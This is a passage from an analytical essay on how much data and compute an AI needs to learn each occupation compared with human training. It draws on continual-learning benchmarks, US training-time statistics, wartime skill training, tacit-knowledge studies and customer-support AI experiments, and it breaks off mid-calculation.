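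The critic's explanation doesn't necessarily support premise 4. Imagined practice replaces real experience with computation, so an AI could learn a job from as few examples as a person needs and still use a great deal of compute on each one. Byrnes expects a better algorithm to reduce both the examples and the compute needed. Neither Byrnes nor the critic has demonstrated a system that learns ordinary occupations this way, but they agree that current AI lacks something important for learning as people do.

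### Learning without retraining

The essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* notes that a few examples in a prompt can teach a model a new notation, writing style or set of coding conventions, often about as efficiently as a person learns them. Developers don't need hundreds of experts to teach a model skills this close to what it already knows.

The parameters don't change during the conversation, so when it ends, the model loses what it learned. The essay compares this to anterograde amnesia, a condition in which people keep their old memories but can't form new ones. Developers work around it by saving notes and summaries for the model to read next time. These notes may be enough for many jobs. But the essay suggests that learning from a prompt probably recombines ideas the model already has, and that forming new ones may require changing the parameters.

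Google researchers have tried changing a model's parameters while it is in use. In one experiment, models learned Manchu and then Kalamang, two languages with few speakers, from material in the prompt. An ordinary model lost much of its ability in Manchu after learning Kalamang, while a version whose parts updated at three different speeds kept nearly all of it. But the largest network these researchers trained from scratch in this line of work had 1.3 billion parameters, and they tested the same idea on an existing network of 8 billion. Frontier models are hundreds of times larger.

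AI researchers have disagreed about how soon such methods will work at full scale. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" in 2025, and that Sutskever later agreed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company had some evidence that the problem was less difficult than it seemed. Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

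### Tests of learning from experience

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measures how much AI systems improve as they work through a series of related problems. One series has 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The AI must discover the database's oddities, such as prices in cents for electronics and in dollars for other goods. It can make up to 15 exploratory searches for each question and scores better if it uses fewer. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and change formats, so the AI also has to discard some of what it has learned.

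To separate learning from existing ability, Asawa and colleagues ran each system both with and without its earlier experience. They then calculated:

gain = (score with experience − score without) ÷ (highest possible score − score without)

The best average gain across six fields was 25.4%, meaning that experience closed about a quarter of the gap between a fresh start and the highest possible score. Claude Sonnet 4.6 achieved this just by keeping the whole history in its prompt, and gained 18.2% when it kept notes instead. ACE, a system designed to build a playbook from experience, gained 8.6% and was the most expensive to run. The systems often retained early mistakes even after feedback exposed them.

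These results suggest that AI can learn on the job to some extent, but that purpose-built memory systems don't yet make AI good at this. Each series stays within one field, so the results don't measure transfer between, say, forecasting disease outbreaks and writing software.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) covers a wider range of work. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks from 89 roles. Each task has five levels, and each level is a new assignment in the same role. Later levels draw on knowledge from earlier ones, and an AI must pass each level to reach the next. The researchers kept the models' parameters fixed but let the systems store notes and reusable procedures between tasks.

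The best system, Claude Opus 5 running in Anthropic's Claude Code software, cleared 47.7% of the 600 levels and completed all five levels of 23.3% of the tasks. These figures are lower than its success rate on the levels it attempted, because a system that fails the first level of a task also misses the other four. A system that didn't improve as it went along, with a constant 75% chance of passing each level, would complete about 23% of the tasks and clear about 45% of the levels, close to the actual result. However, steady success on increasingly hard levels could also reflect learning.

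Feedback after a failure and one chance to revise raised completion by a median of 5.3 percentage points across 17 combinations of model and software. This shows that AI systems can use some corrections, but the gain combines the effect of the feedback with that of a second try. The result also doesn't isolate how much of the lesson carries over to later work.

There is less direct evidence on unfamiliar tasks. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI can learn skills in unfamiliar environments. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 scored higher and worked more efficiently on the test when two settings preserved its earlier reasoning and compressed its history. The improvement required no retraining, so a model's result on a new task depends partly on how well the surrounding software manages its memory.

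### Tests of transfer between subjects

Training a model on one subject after another can weaken the abilities it already has. *One Student, Many Teachers* (2026) compared ways of adding subjects such as mathematics, science and biology to a language model. Ordinary fine-tuning on worked examples, one subject at a time, lowered the model's average score on three tests outside the new subjects from 50.4 to 46.2. It did better with methods in which it produced its own answers and a teacher model corrected them.

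| Method | Average on the trained subjects | Mathematics | Average on other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples, one subject after another | 44.4 | 29.0 | 46.2 |
| A teacher's corrections, one subject after another | 51.9 | 53.0 | 51.3 |
| PromptSD, the paper's new method | 56.2 | 67.2 | 51.7 |

PromptSD also uses a teacher's corrections. The researchers think it improved so much in mathematics because exposure to several subjects brought out ability the model already had. If they are right, this is useful transfer. But school subjects and test questions are much more alike than nursing and accountancy are, and the scores don't show how many fewer examples the model would need for its next subject.

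*Learning, Fast and Slow* comes closer to measuring how much training a skill takes. Its method improves the text in the model's prompt while changing the parameters more slowly. On reasoning tasks, it was up to three times as sample-efficient as reinforcement learning that changed only the parameters. Models trained this way on one task also adapted better to the next. The improvement is real, but a factor of three is small compared with the ratios Patel describes.

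Forgetting matters less if developers follow Sutskever's plan of sending copies of one learner into different jobs. The copy that trains as a bookkeeper can forget biology without affecting the copy that trains as a nurse.

### Uneven results within AI research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives detailed figures on how the company's researchers use AI agents. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that from August 1 to October 18 its agents succeeded without human help in 79% of assignments to monitor training runs for problems, but in only 25% of assignments to write code for inference and serving, which runs finished models for users.

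Both kinds of work belong to AI research, and one company's researchers assigned both, so even within a single field, strength in one kind of work doesn't ensure strength in another. This could be because AI learns skill by skill, or because serving code is simply harder. Newly hired engineers would probably also find some assignments much harder than others, and the figures don't include how much training data the agents had for each kind of work.

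From March to October, the share of tasks that the agents completed without help rose from 23% to 46% for work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for work that would take four to eight hours. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they gave the agents, so the increase can't be attributed to ability alone. The figures also don't show how much OpenAI spent to achieve it.

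### Whether the price per skill is falling

The evidence does not show that the data and compute needed to teach a model each new skill are falling relative to those used in pre-training. To show this, researchers would need to take several generations of pretrained models, teach each one the same unfamiliar job to the same standard, and measure how many examples and how much compute each one needed. The tests above measure something else, usually how much one system improves with experience or how one training method compares with another.

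General improvements in algorithms don't settle the question either. If a new algorithm cuts the compute needed for every kind of training to a tenth, later jobs still need the same fraction of the compute that the general education needs, and the gap in effective compute stays the same. Premise 4 becomes more plausible only if the compute needed for later jobs falls by a larger factor than the compute needed for the general education.

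Spending on expert data is also hard to interpret. Patel expects the expert-data industry's annual revenue to reach tens of billions of dollars soon. Developers could be paying more for each skill, or buying more skills and demanding higher quality while the price of a given skill falls.

The high cost of teaching an AI a skill may do little to slow the automation of common work. Patel compares current AI to a person who must read every public repository on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, before becoming a competent developer. Nobody would train such a person, but an AI can do the reading and then use the skill in billions of sessions. If teaching a skill cost $100 million, that would come to ten cents a session over a billion sessions. Over only 10,000 sessions it would come to $10,000 each, and most customers would hire a person.

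Patel therefore expects AI companies to do well with tasks that many people perform in similar ways, and less well with jobs that regularly present problems far from the training data. He puts software engineering in the second group and would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than when he wrote. He says the companies are relying on automated AI research to solve the problem of sample efficiency for such jobs, as Forethought expects it to. He leaves open whether AI that still learns so inefficiently could do that research.

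## How long people take to learn an occupation

The calculation for 900 occupations used 8,000 hours of training for each, compared with about 105,000 waking hours of upbringing. Premise 2 depends on figures of roughly this size. Cashiers need far less than 8,000 hours to learn the job and surgeons need far more, and in many jobs people keep improving for years after they qualify.

### How the US government measures preparation

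The US government measures training time on a scale called specific vocational preparation (SVP). The Bureau of Labor Statistics defines SVP as the time a typical worker needs to gain the techniques, information and ability for average performance in a particular job. SVP is the sum of the time the job requires in formal education, credentials, earlier work and training after hiring. The scale has nine levels, from a short demonstration to more than ten years.

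O*NET, the Department of Labor's database of occupations, groups these levels into five job zones:

| O*NET job zone | Preparation time |
|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 3 months |
| 2 | Over 3 months and up to 1 year |
| 3 | Over 1 year and up to 2 years |
| 4 | Over 2 years and up to 4 years |
| 5 | Over 4 years |

The zones are rough. O*NET puts electricians in zone 3, although an American electrician's apprenticeship usually lasts four or five years.

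The Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys employers to estimate how many people work in jobs that take a given time to learn. In *Occupational Requirements in the United States* (2024), it reports that 1.7% of workers had jobs that take no more than a four-hour demonstration to learn, and another 34.2% had jobs that take longer than that but no more than a month. Together, these are more than a third of workers. In *Half of civilian workers required over 1 year of preparation time* (2023), the Bureau reports that 53.7% of workers had jobs that needed more than a year of preparation in 2022. The share was 93.3% in business and financial operations, 57.5% in construction and mining, and 16.8% in food preparation and serving.

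The Bureau of Labor Statistics' headline figures give no separate share for jobs that need more than four years. In 2017, the Bureau estimated that 19.1% of workers had jobs that needed two to four years. Subtracting that from 53.7% leaves about 35%, which includes jobs that need one to two years, so the share needing more than four years should be lower. This limit is rough because the Bureau advises against comparing its estimates from different years. Few of these jobs require an advanced degree. In 2025, 2.6% of workers had jobs that required a master's degree and 1.7% had jobs that required a professional degree, such as one in medicine or law, according to the Bureau's *Occupational Requirements Survey*.

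These figures all count workers, but Davidson's scale weights tasks by pay. Jobs that require little training usually pay less, so they make up a smaller share of the work on that scale than of the workforce.

### A cashier, an electrician and a surgeon

In the 2024 survey, 95.9% of cashiers had jobs that take between a few hours and a month to learn. A month of full-time work is about 170 hours.

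An apprentice electrician in the United States typically works 2,000 hours a year under supervision and takes at least 144 hours of classes a year. That comes to 8,576 hours over four years, or 10,720 over five.

An American general surgeon usually spends four years at college, four at medical school and five as a resident, a qualified doctor who trains while working in a hospital. Residents may work up to 80 hours a week, averaged over four weeks. A resident who works 80 hours a week for 48 weeks a year trains for 19,200 hours over the five years. If college takes 1,500 hours a year and medical school 2,500, then college, medical school and residency together take 35,200 hours. Some surgeons then train for another year or more in a narrower field.

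| Occupation | What the total includes | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Cashier | Up to a month at work | 170 at most |
| Electrician | Four years of supervised work and classes | 8,576 |
| General surgeon | College, medical school and residency | 35,200 |

The electrician's total is close to the 8,000 hours in the earlier calculation, but using 8,000 hours for a cashier would overstate the training at least 47-fold. Many of the workers in short-training jobs are in a few large occupations, such as cashiers and waiters, so correcting the overstatement would reduce the total for 900 occupations by less than one would expect from the share of workers in these jobs.

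### Schooling before the job and improvement after it

Someone who doubts premise 2 can object that these totals leave out learning that happens before and after the period they count. A trainee accountant has already spent about 13,000 hours at school and can calculate percentages and read a contract. SVP leaves out this general education. It may also leave out part of a degree, since the Department of Labor has long counted a bachelor's degree as only two years of SVP when it assesses jobs for foreign workers.

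A qualification can also come well before real proficiency. The Bureau's glossary says SVP measures the time needed for average performance, but the technical note to its 2024 figures says "basic performance". Employers often want more. In the same survey, 42.9% of workers had jobs that required prior work experience.

Surgeons can improve substantially after their formal training ends. Vickers and colleagues (2007) studied 72 practising surgeons who had removed the prostates of 7,765 men with prostate cancer. They estimated that the cancer would return within five years in 17.9% of patients if the surgeon had done 10 such operations before, and in 10.7% if the surgeon had done 250.

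Research on elite performers suggests an even longer period. In 1973 Herbert Simon and William Chase observed that nobody seemed to become a chess grandmaster with less than about ten years of intense effort. In *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance* (1993), the psychologist Anders Ericsson and colleagues proposed deliberate practice as an explanation. Unlike playing a favourite piece of music for pleasure, deliberate practice means working on particular weaknesses through exercises that a teacher has usually designed, with feedback and repetition.

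Ericsson and colleagues asked violin students at a music academy in West Berlin to estimate how much they had practised alone since they took up the instrument. By the age of eighteen, the students their professors considered the best had practised for an average of 7,410 hours, compared with 5,301 for the good students and 3,420 for those training to be music teachers. By the age of twenty, the best had passed 10,000 hours.

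Premise 2 would look much weaker if every occupation needed a decade of deliberate practice after qualification. But 10,000 hours is less than a tenth of the waking hours in an upbringing. Ericsson and colleagues also found that people could rarely keep up deliberate practice for more than about four hours a day. At that rate 10,000 hours takes nearly seven years, so the decade is partly due to fatigue.

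The objection about schooling is weaker, because the hours at school count only once, as part of making the learner, however many jobs there are to learn.

### What practice explains

Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald (2014) tested Ericsson's account by combining 88 studies with 11,135 participants in total. They estimated how much of the variance in performance between people was associated with differences in deliberate practice.

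| Field | Share of variance that practice accounted for |
|---|---|
| Games | 26% |
| Music | 21% |
| Sports | 18% |
| Education | 4% |
| Professions | Less than 1% |

A 2018 correction changed these figures slightly but not the pattern. The result for professions was statistically indistinguishable from zero and came from only a few studies, in fields such as computer programming and flying military aircraft.

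These percentages don't show how many hours a job takes to learn. If every surgeon in a study had trained for 20,000 hours, hours of training could not explain any of the differences in their skill, yet none of them could operate without that training. The result for professions is therefore compatible with both short and long training. It does count against the idea that anyone who puts in enough hours will reach the same level.

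Ericsson replied that many of the activities Macnamara and colleagues had included were not deliberate practice as he defined it, because no teacher had designed them for the individual. Macnamara and Maitra (2019) later repeated the violin study, with mixed results. The less accomplished violinists had practised for about 6,000 hours by the age of twenty, compared with about 11,000 for both the good and the best groups.

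Learning time also varies widely. Gobet and Campitelli (2007) found that chess players took about 11,000 hours of practice on average to reach master level, but the fastest took about 3,000 and the slowest more than 23,000. The fastest learner is the more relevant example for an AI developer, because the argument requires only one learner to copy.

Most of this research is about people who compete to be the best, but an AI reaches Davidson's 100% mark when it does each task as well as a human professional. For example, an AI accountant has to match human accountants, most of whom have never practised their skills through repeated drills.

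### Training time that teaches little

Some training lasts longer than learning the job requires. Adam Smith complained about this in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), when English law still required seven-year apprenticeships in many trades. He thought a few weeks of lessons could explain how to make even clocks and watches. He conceded that manual dexterity takes much practice, but thought young people would practise more diligently if employers paid them in proportion to the work they did and charged them for the materials they spoiled.

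Modern licensing rules can also have little to do with how hard the work is to learn. The Institute for Justice, a law firm that campaigns against such rules, compared American requirements in *License to Work* (2012). On average, states required 372 days of education and experience for a cosmetologist, about eleven times the 33 days required for an emergency medical technician.

Surgical training mixes learning with other work. The American Board of Surgery requires a resident to perform at least 850 operations. If an average operation lasts two hours, that is 1,700 hours, or 9% of the 19,200 hours in residency. Residents spend much of the rest caring for patients before and after surgery, being on call and doing paperwork. This work teaches them some of the judgement a surgeon needs, but it also supplies hospitals with doctors who work long hours for much less than a qualified surgeon earns.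 Residents also have to wait for suitable patients to arrive.

Nobody knows how far training could shrink without making surgeons worse. In 2004 Chikwe, de Souza and Pepper warned in the medical journal *BMJ* that British reforms would cut the hours of surgical training from about 30,000 to about 6,000, which they considered far too few. The size of the change shows that policy, as well as the difficulty of surgery, determines how long surgeons train.

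### Wartime training in the United States

During the Second World War, American manufacturers had to train many people quickly. In the summer of 1940, arms production needed another 350 lens grinders, and people in the trade thought lens grinding took five years or more to master. The government had just founded the Training Within Industry Service to help manufacturers with such shortages. The Service's final report, which covers 1940 to 1945, describes a reduction in training from sixty months to less than four, according to a summary on AllAboutLean, a website on manufacturing methods.

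The new workers learned only part of the old trade, so the sixty months and the four months were training times for different jobs and do not show a 15-fold improvement in teaching. *How to Quickly Multiply Skilled Workers* retells the account that the Service's director, Channing Dooley, gave to the International Labour Organisation in 1946. The Service's team divided lens grinding into 20 operations and found that only a few required precision work. It proposed to teach newcomers the 14 easier operations and keep the experienced grinders on the most advanced work.

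If all 20 operations had taken equal time to learn, dropping six would have saved 18 of the 60 months. The rest of the reduction must have come from those six being much harder to learn, from better teaching, or from removing years in which trainees mostly did routine work. The accounts of the case don't separate these causes.

Teaching did change. In *TWI 監督者訓練プログラム導入の歴史的意義*, a history of the programme that draws on the final report, Otsuka (大塚, 2013) describes how Michael Kane of the Service divided the making of a gunsight prism into 14 steps. Kane arranged the steps in the order that was easiest to learn rather than the order of production. Cleaning, for example, came fourth in production but second in training. For each step, Kane listed a few "key points" on which success depended, such as how hard to press and how many strokes to make.

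Factories used the same approach for other precision work. The Office of Production Management's *Meeting the Need for Skilled Workers in a New Airplane Engine Plant* describes a factory that the Wright Corporation opened in Ohio in 1941. Wright could not hire enough skilled machinists, so it divided their work into single operations, most of which had to be accurate to two ten-thousandths of an inch. A new machine operator spent a week on blueprints, measuring instruments and workshop mathematics, three weeks learning one machine, and then six to eight weeks on the production line beside an experienced operator. At 40 hours a week, this training would take 400 to 480 hours.

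Wright accepted only high-school or vocational-school graduates for the initial course, and many had spent two or more years at college. This fits premise 2, since people with a long general education learned demanding work in about three months. But each learned only one machine, and Wright continued to train all-round craftsmen through apprenticeships. Wright also brought in more than 200 supervisors and other key staff from its existing factories. Rapid training at the army's Frankford Arsenal in Philadelphia depended on a much smaller core of experts. Optics & Photonics News' *The manufacture of military optics at the Frankford Arsenal during W.W. II* reports that the arsenal's optical shop grew from 11 people in 1935 to 1,100 at the end of 1943, and that several of the original 11 still managed it.

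Most reported savings were smaller than the cut of fourteen fifteenths in lens grinding. Huntzinger's *The Roots of Lean* reproduces the Service's figures on factories that used its programmes. In May 1943, 48% of the factories reporting results said they had cut training time by at least a quarter, and by September 1945 all of those reporting said so. The factories supplied these figures themselves.

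The wartime evidence supports the claim that people can learn a useful part of a skilled trade in a few months, but it also suggests that the rest may take much longer. Newcomers to lens grinding learned 70% of the operations in less than four months, while the other 30% may have accounted for most of the five years needed to learn the full trade. If AI learned occupations in the same way, developers could automate much of a job with little training and then need several times as much for the remainder. Learning the full trade would still take about 10,000 working hours.

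### Calendar time and computation

The surgeon's education is one of the hardest tests of premise 2, so it is useful to see what it does to the ratio of job training to upbringing:

35,200 hours ÷ 105,000 hours ≈ 0.34

Learning surgery therefore adds about a third to the computation that went into the learner, or 0.13 orders of magnitude (OOMs). Another ten years of practice at 2,500 hours a year would raise the increase to 57%, or 0.2 OOMs. Even if all 900 occupations took 35,200 hours each and had nothing in common, learning them all would take about 300 times as much computation as the upbringing. That is 2.5 OOMs, compared with 1.8 if each occupation takes 8,000 hours. Longer training weakens the argument somewhat, but it can't by itself produce a gap of 4 OOMs if the AI learns as efficiently as a person.

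The number of years a person spends in training is a poor guide to how much computation learning an occupation takes. An apprentice electrician works for only 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year. A software learner could study without breaks, and its developer could pause it, using no computation, while it waited for the next case. It might also run faster than a person. At ten times human speed, it could complete the electrician's 8,576 hours of training in 36 days with the same number of operations. But this speedup applies only to reading, recorded work and simulation, because real construction would still take as long as it does now.

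Some delays would remain, and slow feedback is the hardest to avoid. A surgeon who wants to know whether an operation prevented cancer from returning within five years has to wait five years, and so would an AI, however many copies of it were running. Hospital records of what happened to millions of past patients can help, but they can't show the result of a technique that nobody has tried.

Rare events are less of an obstacle for an AI with many copies, provided that each copy can learn from what the others see. Malignant hyperthermia, a dangerous reaction to some anaesthetics, occurs in perhaps one in 100,000 operations. An anaesthetist who treats 500 patients a year would see a case about once every 200 years. A thousand copies of an AI, each with the same workload, would together see about five a year. Human anaesthetists prepare for this emergency through textbooks and simulations, so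 a learner doesn't always need to see an event to be ready for it.

Access to real cases may be a bigger obstacle. Hospitals let residents operate because experienced surgeons supervise them and can take over. Hospitals would need good reasons to let an untrained AI do the same, and patients would have to agree. However, once an AI had completed its 850 operations, the developer could copy the trained AI, whereas every new human surgeon needs another 850.

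These delays could lengthen the time between AI that does 20% of cognitive work and AI that does all of it, without widening the effective FLOP gap, because waiting years for a patient to recover uses no training computation. But a developer who tries to avoid the wait may widen the FLOP gap. Suppose an AI replaces each of the 850 operations with 1,000 simulated attempts of two hours each. It would then practise for 1.7 million hours, about 16 times as long as the upbringing. This would add 1.2 OOMs for surgery alone, not counting the computation needed to run the simulator.

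## Knowledge that workers cannot put into words

New operators at the Wright Corporation's wartime engine plant spent one week on classroom subjects and the rest of their training at the machines. A manual could have replaced much of the classroom week but less of the machine training, because skilled workers rely partly on tacit knowledge, which they use but cannot fully state. An AI could read everything written about an occupation and still lack this knowledge.

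### Polanyi's claim and Autor's use of it

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell." For example, people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but usually can't explain how.

In an earlier book, *Personal Knowledge* (1958), Polanyi discussed how cyclists keep their balance. A cyclist who starts to fall to the right steers to the right. For a given lean, the sharpness of the turn must be inversely proportional to the square of the speed, so a cyclist moving half as fast must turn four times as sharply. Few cyclists know this rule, and a beginner who memorized it would still fall off. Polanyi argued that skilled people often can't state the rules they follow, and that learning the rules doesn't give anyone the skill. He concluded that such skills pass from master to apprentice by example.

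The economist David Autor used Polanyi's claim to explain which work computers had taken over. In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014), he pointed out that a conventional program needs explicit rules for every step. Programmers could write rules for bookkeeping and repetitive assembly because people already understood these tasks as procedures, but not for cracking an egg on the edge of a bowl or writing a persuasive paragraph. Computers therefore replaced many clerks and production workers in the middle of the pay scale. They had less effect on managers and professionals, whose work takes judgment, or on cleaners and waiters, whose work takes physical adaptability.

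Autor described two ways around the problem. Engineers can simplify a machine's surroundings so that it needs less judgment, as they do in warehouses built for robots. Or they can use machine learning, in which a computer infers from examples what nobody can state as a rule. In 2014, Autor found the results of machine learning uneven. Language models have since learned to write persuasive paragraphs, although nobody has written down the rules for writing them. Autor's argument explains well why conventional programming stalled, but it doesn't rule out machines learning such tasks from examples.

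### Three kinds of unwritten knowledge

Tacit knowledge covers several things that an AI would have to acquire in different ways.

| Kind | Example | What a learner needs |
|---|---|---|
| Bodily skill | How hard to press a lens against a grinding tool | Something to handle, and a sense of touch or force |
| Judgment formed on many cases | When a support agent should ask another question before suggesting a fix | Many cases and their outcomes |
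| Local knowledge | Which manager at a firm really decides about refunds | Time at that workplace, or access to its records |

Bodily skill is the hardest of these to record. A video of a lens grinder shows how the hands move but not how hard they press. Bodily skill still matters to the argument, because Davidson's scale counts the brain's part in manual work. People may also inherit some of their motor skill, which would make the human example less helpful for this kind of knowledge.

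Judgment can leave a much better record. A support agent may not be able to explain when to ask another question, but thousands of saved conversations show when good agents asked one and what happened next.

Local knowledge is often unwritten only because nobody had a reason to write it down. *Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) surveyed 1,039 employed Americans about expertise that went beyond their firm's documents and training materials. More than 80% said they had some or a lot of such expertise in dealing with clients and in managing projects. The survey didn't test whether they could explain this knowledge if asked.

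### The laboratories that copied a laser

The sociologist Harry Collins studied how unwritten knowledge spread among physicists trying to copy a new device, the TEA (transversely excited atmospheric) laser. It used carbon dioxide at ordinary air pressure, which gave it more power than earlier gas lasers. But at that pressure, electricity tends to jump through the gas in an arc instead of spreading evenly. A Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins calls Origin, solved the problem in 1968 and announced the laser in 1970.

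For *The TEA Set* (1974), Collins located seven British laboratories that had built or were building a TEA laser in the summer of 1971. He interviewed scientists at all of them and later at five laboratories in North America. The laser suited his study because it was easy to tell whether one worked. It was also small and fairly cheap, and someone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

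Nobody Collins spoke to had built a laser from written sources alone, even with unpublished reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with one that had a working laser. In four of the twelve such transfers of knowledge that Collins mapped, people had moved to another laboratory for a time. Many laboratories failed after a first visit and had to go back or call with more questions. Scientists twice described failing to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built a laser.

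The written instructions fell short for several reasons, only some of which involved tacit knowledge. Scientists deliberately held back some information. One at Origin said that an article always gave enough to prove the work had been done but never enough for a reader to repeat it. Laboratories that saw each other as competitors answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing further.

In other cases the builders didn't know which details mattered. A scientist from Origin recognized only from experience that another laboratory's laser worked because of the inductance of its transformer, an electrical property that people then thought insignificant. The electrodes of a more advanced version needed less precision than some builders thought. The laboratory that supplied the design sent equations for their shape and gave the impression that they had to be made very precisely. One laboratory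 found this impossible, and may have lost six months and £2,000 as a result. Another British laboratory made a working laser with electrodes it had filed roughly to shape, and an American one did so with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

Collins recognized that he had chosen a case that favoured his argument. The field was new, so physicists hadn't learned its tricks as students, and they wrote the early articles mainly to establish who had been first. A later article included scale drawings and lists of part numbers, but an American laboratory that set out to follow it still began by telephoning the authors, and changed the electrode material after the call.

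Laboratories usually learned to build the laser through contact with one that had already done so, but this can't have been the only way, because Origin had no working laser to visit. Its scientists built theirs by trial and error, and a British and a French laboratory built the advanced version no more than six months after Origin did. Collins and Evans, in *Tacit Knowledge, Replication, Expertise, and Democracy*, say that people can gain scientists' tacit knowledge only through social interaction. This seems too strong for the people who build a device first, although teaching clearly saved the later laboratories a great deal of experimenting.

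When laboratories have little contact, tacit knowledge can take many years to pass between them. Physicists in Russia measured the quality factor of sapphire, which indicates how slowly its vibrations die away, about twenty years before anyone in the West repeated the measurements, in 1999. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, attributes at least part of the delay to tacit knowledge that had not reached Western laboratories.

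Copying can also reveal unwritten knowledge. In *Replication after Collins*, Brenninkmeijer, Derksen and colleagues (2026) observed psychologists repeating earlier experiments. They found that the work forced the psychologists to think about what counted as the same experiment and what part skill and experience played in it.

### Reading about a job and learning to do it

A language model trained on every article about the TEA laser available in 1971 would have lacked much the same information as the laboratories that failed to build one. Running more computation over those articles would not have supplied it, unless the model worked out from general physics that the transformer was worth checking. Tacit knowledge is therefore a difficulty for systems that learn an occupation from what people have written about it.

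Tacit knowledge is a much weaker objection to premise 3, which supposes an AI that learns from experience as people do. The British physicists also began without the knowledge they needed and acquired it through visits, advice and failed attempts. Trainee nurses and electricians start in the same position. If a human novice can acquire a skill without a full written account of it, an equally capable learner could too, given similar opportunities. The objection then concerns whether the AI would have access to practice, correction and colleagues.

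An AI can get practice in some jobs much more easily than in others. It can practise bookkeeping on copies of old accounts, but to practise building lasers it needs a laboratory and something to handle the parts.

A teacher can correct someone's work without stating any rules. An experienced editor, for example, can reject a paragraph without being able to say what is wrong with it. A learning algorithm can use repeated verdicts like this, but an AI may need many of them because each carries less information than an explanation.

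A learner needs colleagues who are willing to help. Physicists held back information from laboratories that might compete with them for prestige, and workers may have a stronger reason to hold it back from an AI that could replace them.

### A study of customer-support agents

The best-known field evidence that machine learning can capture unwritten skill comes from technical support. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered small businesses' questions by text chat for a large American software company. A typical chat lasted about 40 minutes, largely because the agent had to work out what was wrong.

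A supplier built an assistant by further training GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, on the company's past chats. The chats were labelled with results, such as whether the agent had solved the problem, and the training gave extra weight to chats by the best agents. Nobody wrote down when to ask a clarifying question or how to calm an angry customer. The assistant suggested replies and linked to technical documents, and the agent decided whether to use them.

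The company introduced the assistant gradually, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, and 1,636 agents received it. This let Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare agents who had the assistant with agents who didn't have it yet or never got it. In simplified form, they estimated:

issues resolved per hour = agent's usual level + effect of the month + effect of experience + b × A

A is 1 if the agent has the assistant and 0 otherwise, so b is the gain from having it. The estimate of b is 0.30 issues an hour, or 15% of the average of 1.97 that agents resolved beforehand.

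| Agents | Change in issues resolved per hour |
|---|---|
| All agents with the assistant | +15% |
| Least skilled fifth | +36% |
| Most skilled fifth | No significant change |
| More than a year of experience | No significant change |

New agents who had the assistant resolved 2.5 issues an hour after two months, while agents without it took eight to ten months to reach that rate. For the most skilled agents, the share of problems solved and customer satisfaction both fell slightly. This pattern would be expected if the assistant passed on the best agents' methods, since those agents would have little to learn from their own methods.

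Two other results support this explanation. The less skilled agents began to write more like the most skilled, with similarity rising from 0.55 to 0.61 on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. And during outages of the assistant, agents who had used it for several months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it. This benefit appeared mainly among agents who had followed its suggestions closely, so they seem to have learned from it. Outages were rare, so these estimates are imprecise.

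The assistant had never dealt with a customer alone, yet it apparently passed on a skill, which the middlemen in Collins's study could not do. But it had learned from records of people using the skill, while the middlemen had only information about a device. The agents could also try each suggestion immediately on a real customer.

Support chat is an unusually easy case because the work consists of text the company had already saved, whereas an article about a laser only describes the work. The experiment measured people using an assistant, not an AI doing the job alone, and it covered one company with fairly stable products. Some of the gain may have come from quicker typing, polite stock phrases or links to documents, none of which requires tacit skill. Managers chose which agents received the assistant first, although a randomized pilot with about 50 workers gave similar results. GPT-3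 is far weaker than current models, so the results are weak evidence of how much skill today's systems could capture.

A larger experiment at Alibaba had more mixed results. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Generative AI in Action* that the company randomly gave some of its customer-service agents an assistant it had trained on its own service chats. These agents worked faster and received better ratings, but their customers were just as likely to return with the same problem within three days. The assistant may therefore have captured more about how to conduct a conversation than about how to solve the problem. However, Alibaba's chats were short and followed standard procedures, so there may have been little room to solve problems better.

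The fifth of Alibaba's agents with the best earlier ratings got lower ratings with the assistant, and more of their customers came back for more help. Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted these agents' routines. The agents handled several chats at once, and they spent longer away from each one when they used the assistant. The decline is therefore not clear evidence that the assistant's advice was worse than the agents' own judgment.

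### Recording experts and learning a firm's habits

Some companies now record work partly to train AI on it. Cullen and colleagues describe software that records employees' screens as they click through applications and copy data between forms, then builds a program to repeat the routine. According to *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026), Meta has recorded employees' screens and keystrokes to train AI agents. Forethought cites reports that OpenAI paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations for Project Mercury.

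Recordings of this kind can supply steps that are missing from the finished work. For example, a screen recording may show which assumptions a banker tried and abandoned while building a spreadsheet, but it doesn't show what the banker noticed and decided to ignore.

A firm can also collect its workers' judgment without setting out to record it. Ekelhart and colleagues give the example of a support worker who rejects an AI's reply and writes one that grants a customer an exception for hardship. The firm saves both replies, and a quality team approves the worker's version as an example for the AI to look up in similar cases. Later, the firm can train the model on the pair to teach it which reply is better, and use the result in its next assistant. The worker never has to state a general rule about hardship. The example illustrates how existing techniques fit together, but Ekelhart and colleagues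 don't measure how well an AI trained this way performs.

Ekelhart and colleagues distinguish knowledge that a firm keeps in notes and saved examples from knowledge stored in a model's parameters through training. Much local knowledge could probably stay in notes. This would require almost no training compute, though the model would use some compute each time it read them.

Local knowledge could otherwise be expensive in total, because a developer can't learn it once and copy it everywhere. The United States has roughly 6 million firms with employees. If one copy of a general learner spent 160 hours learning the habits of each firm, the total would be:

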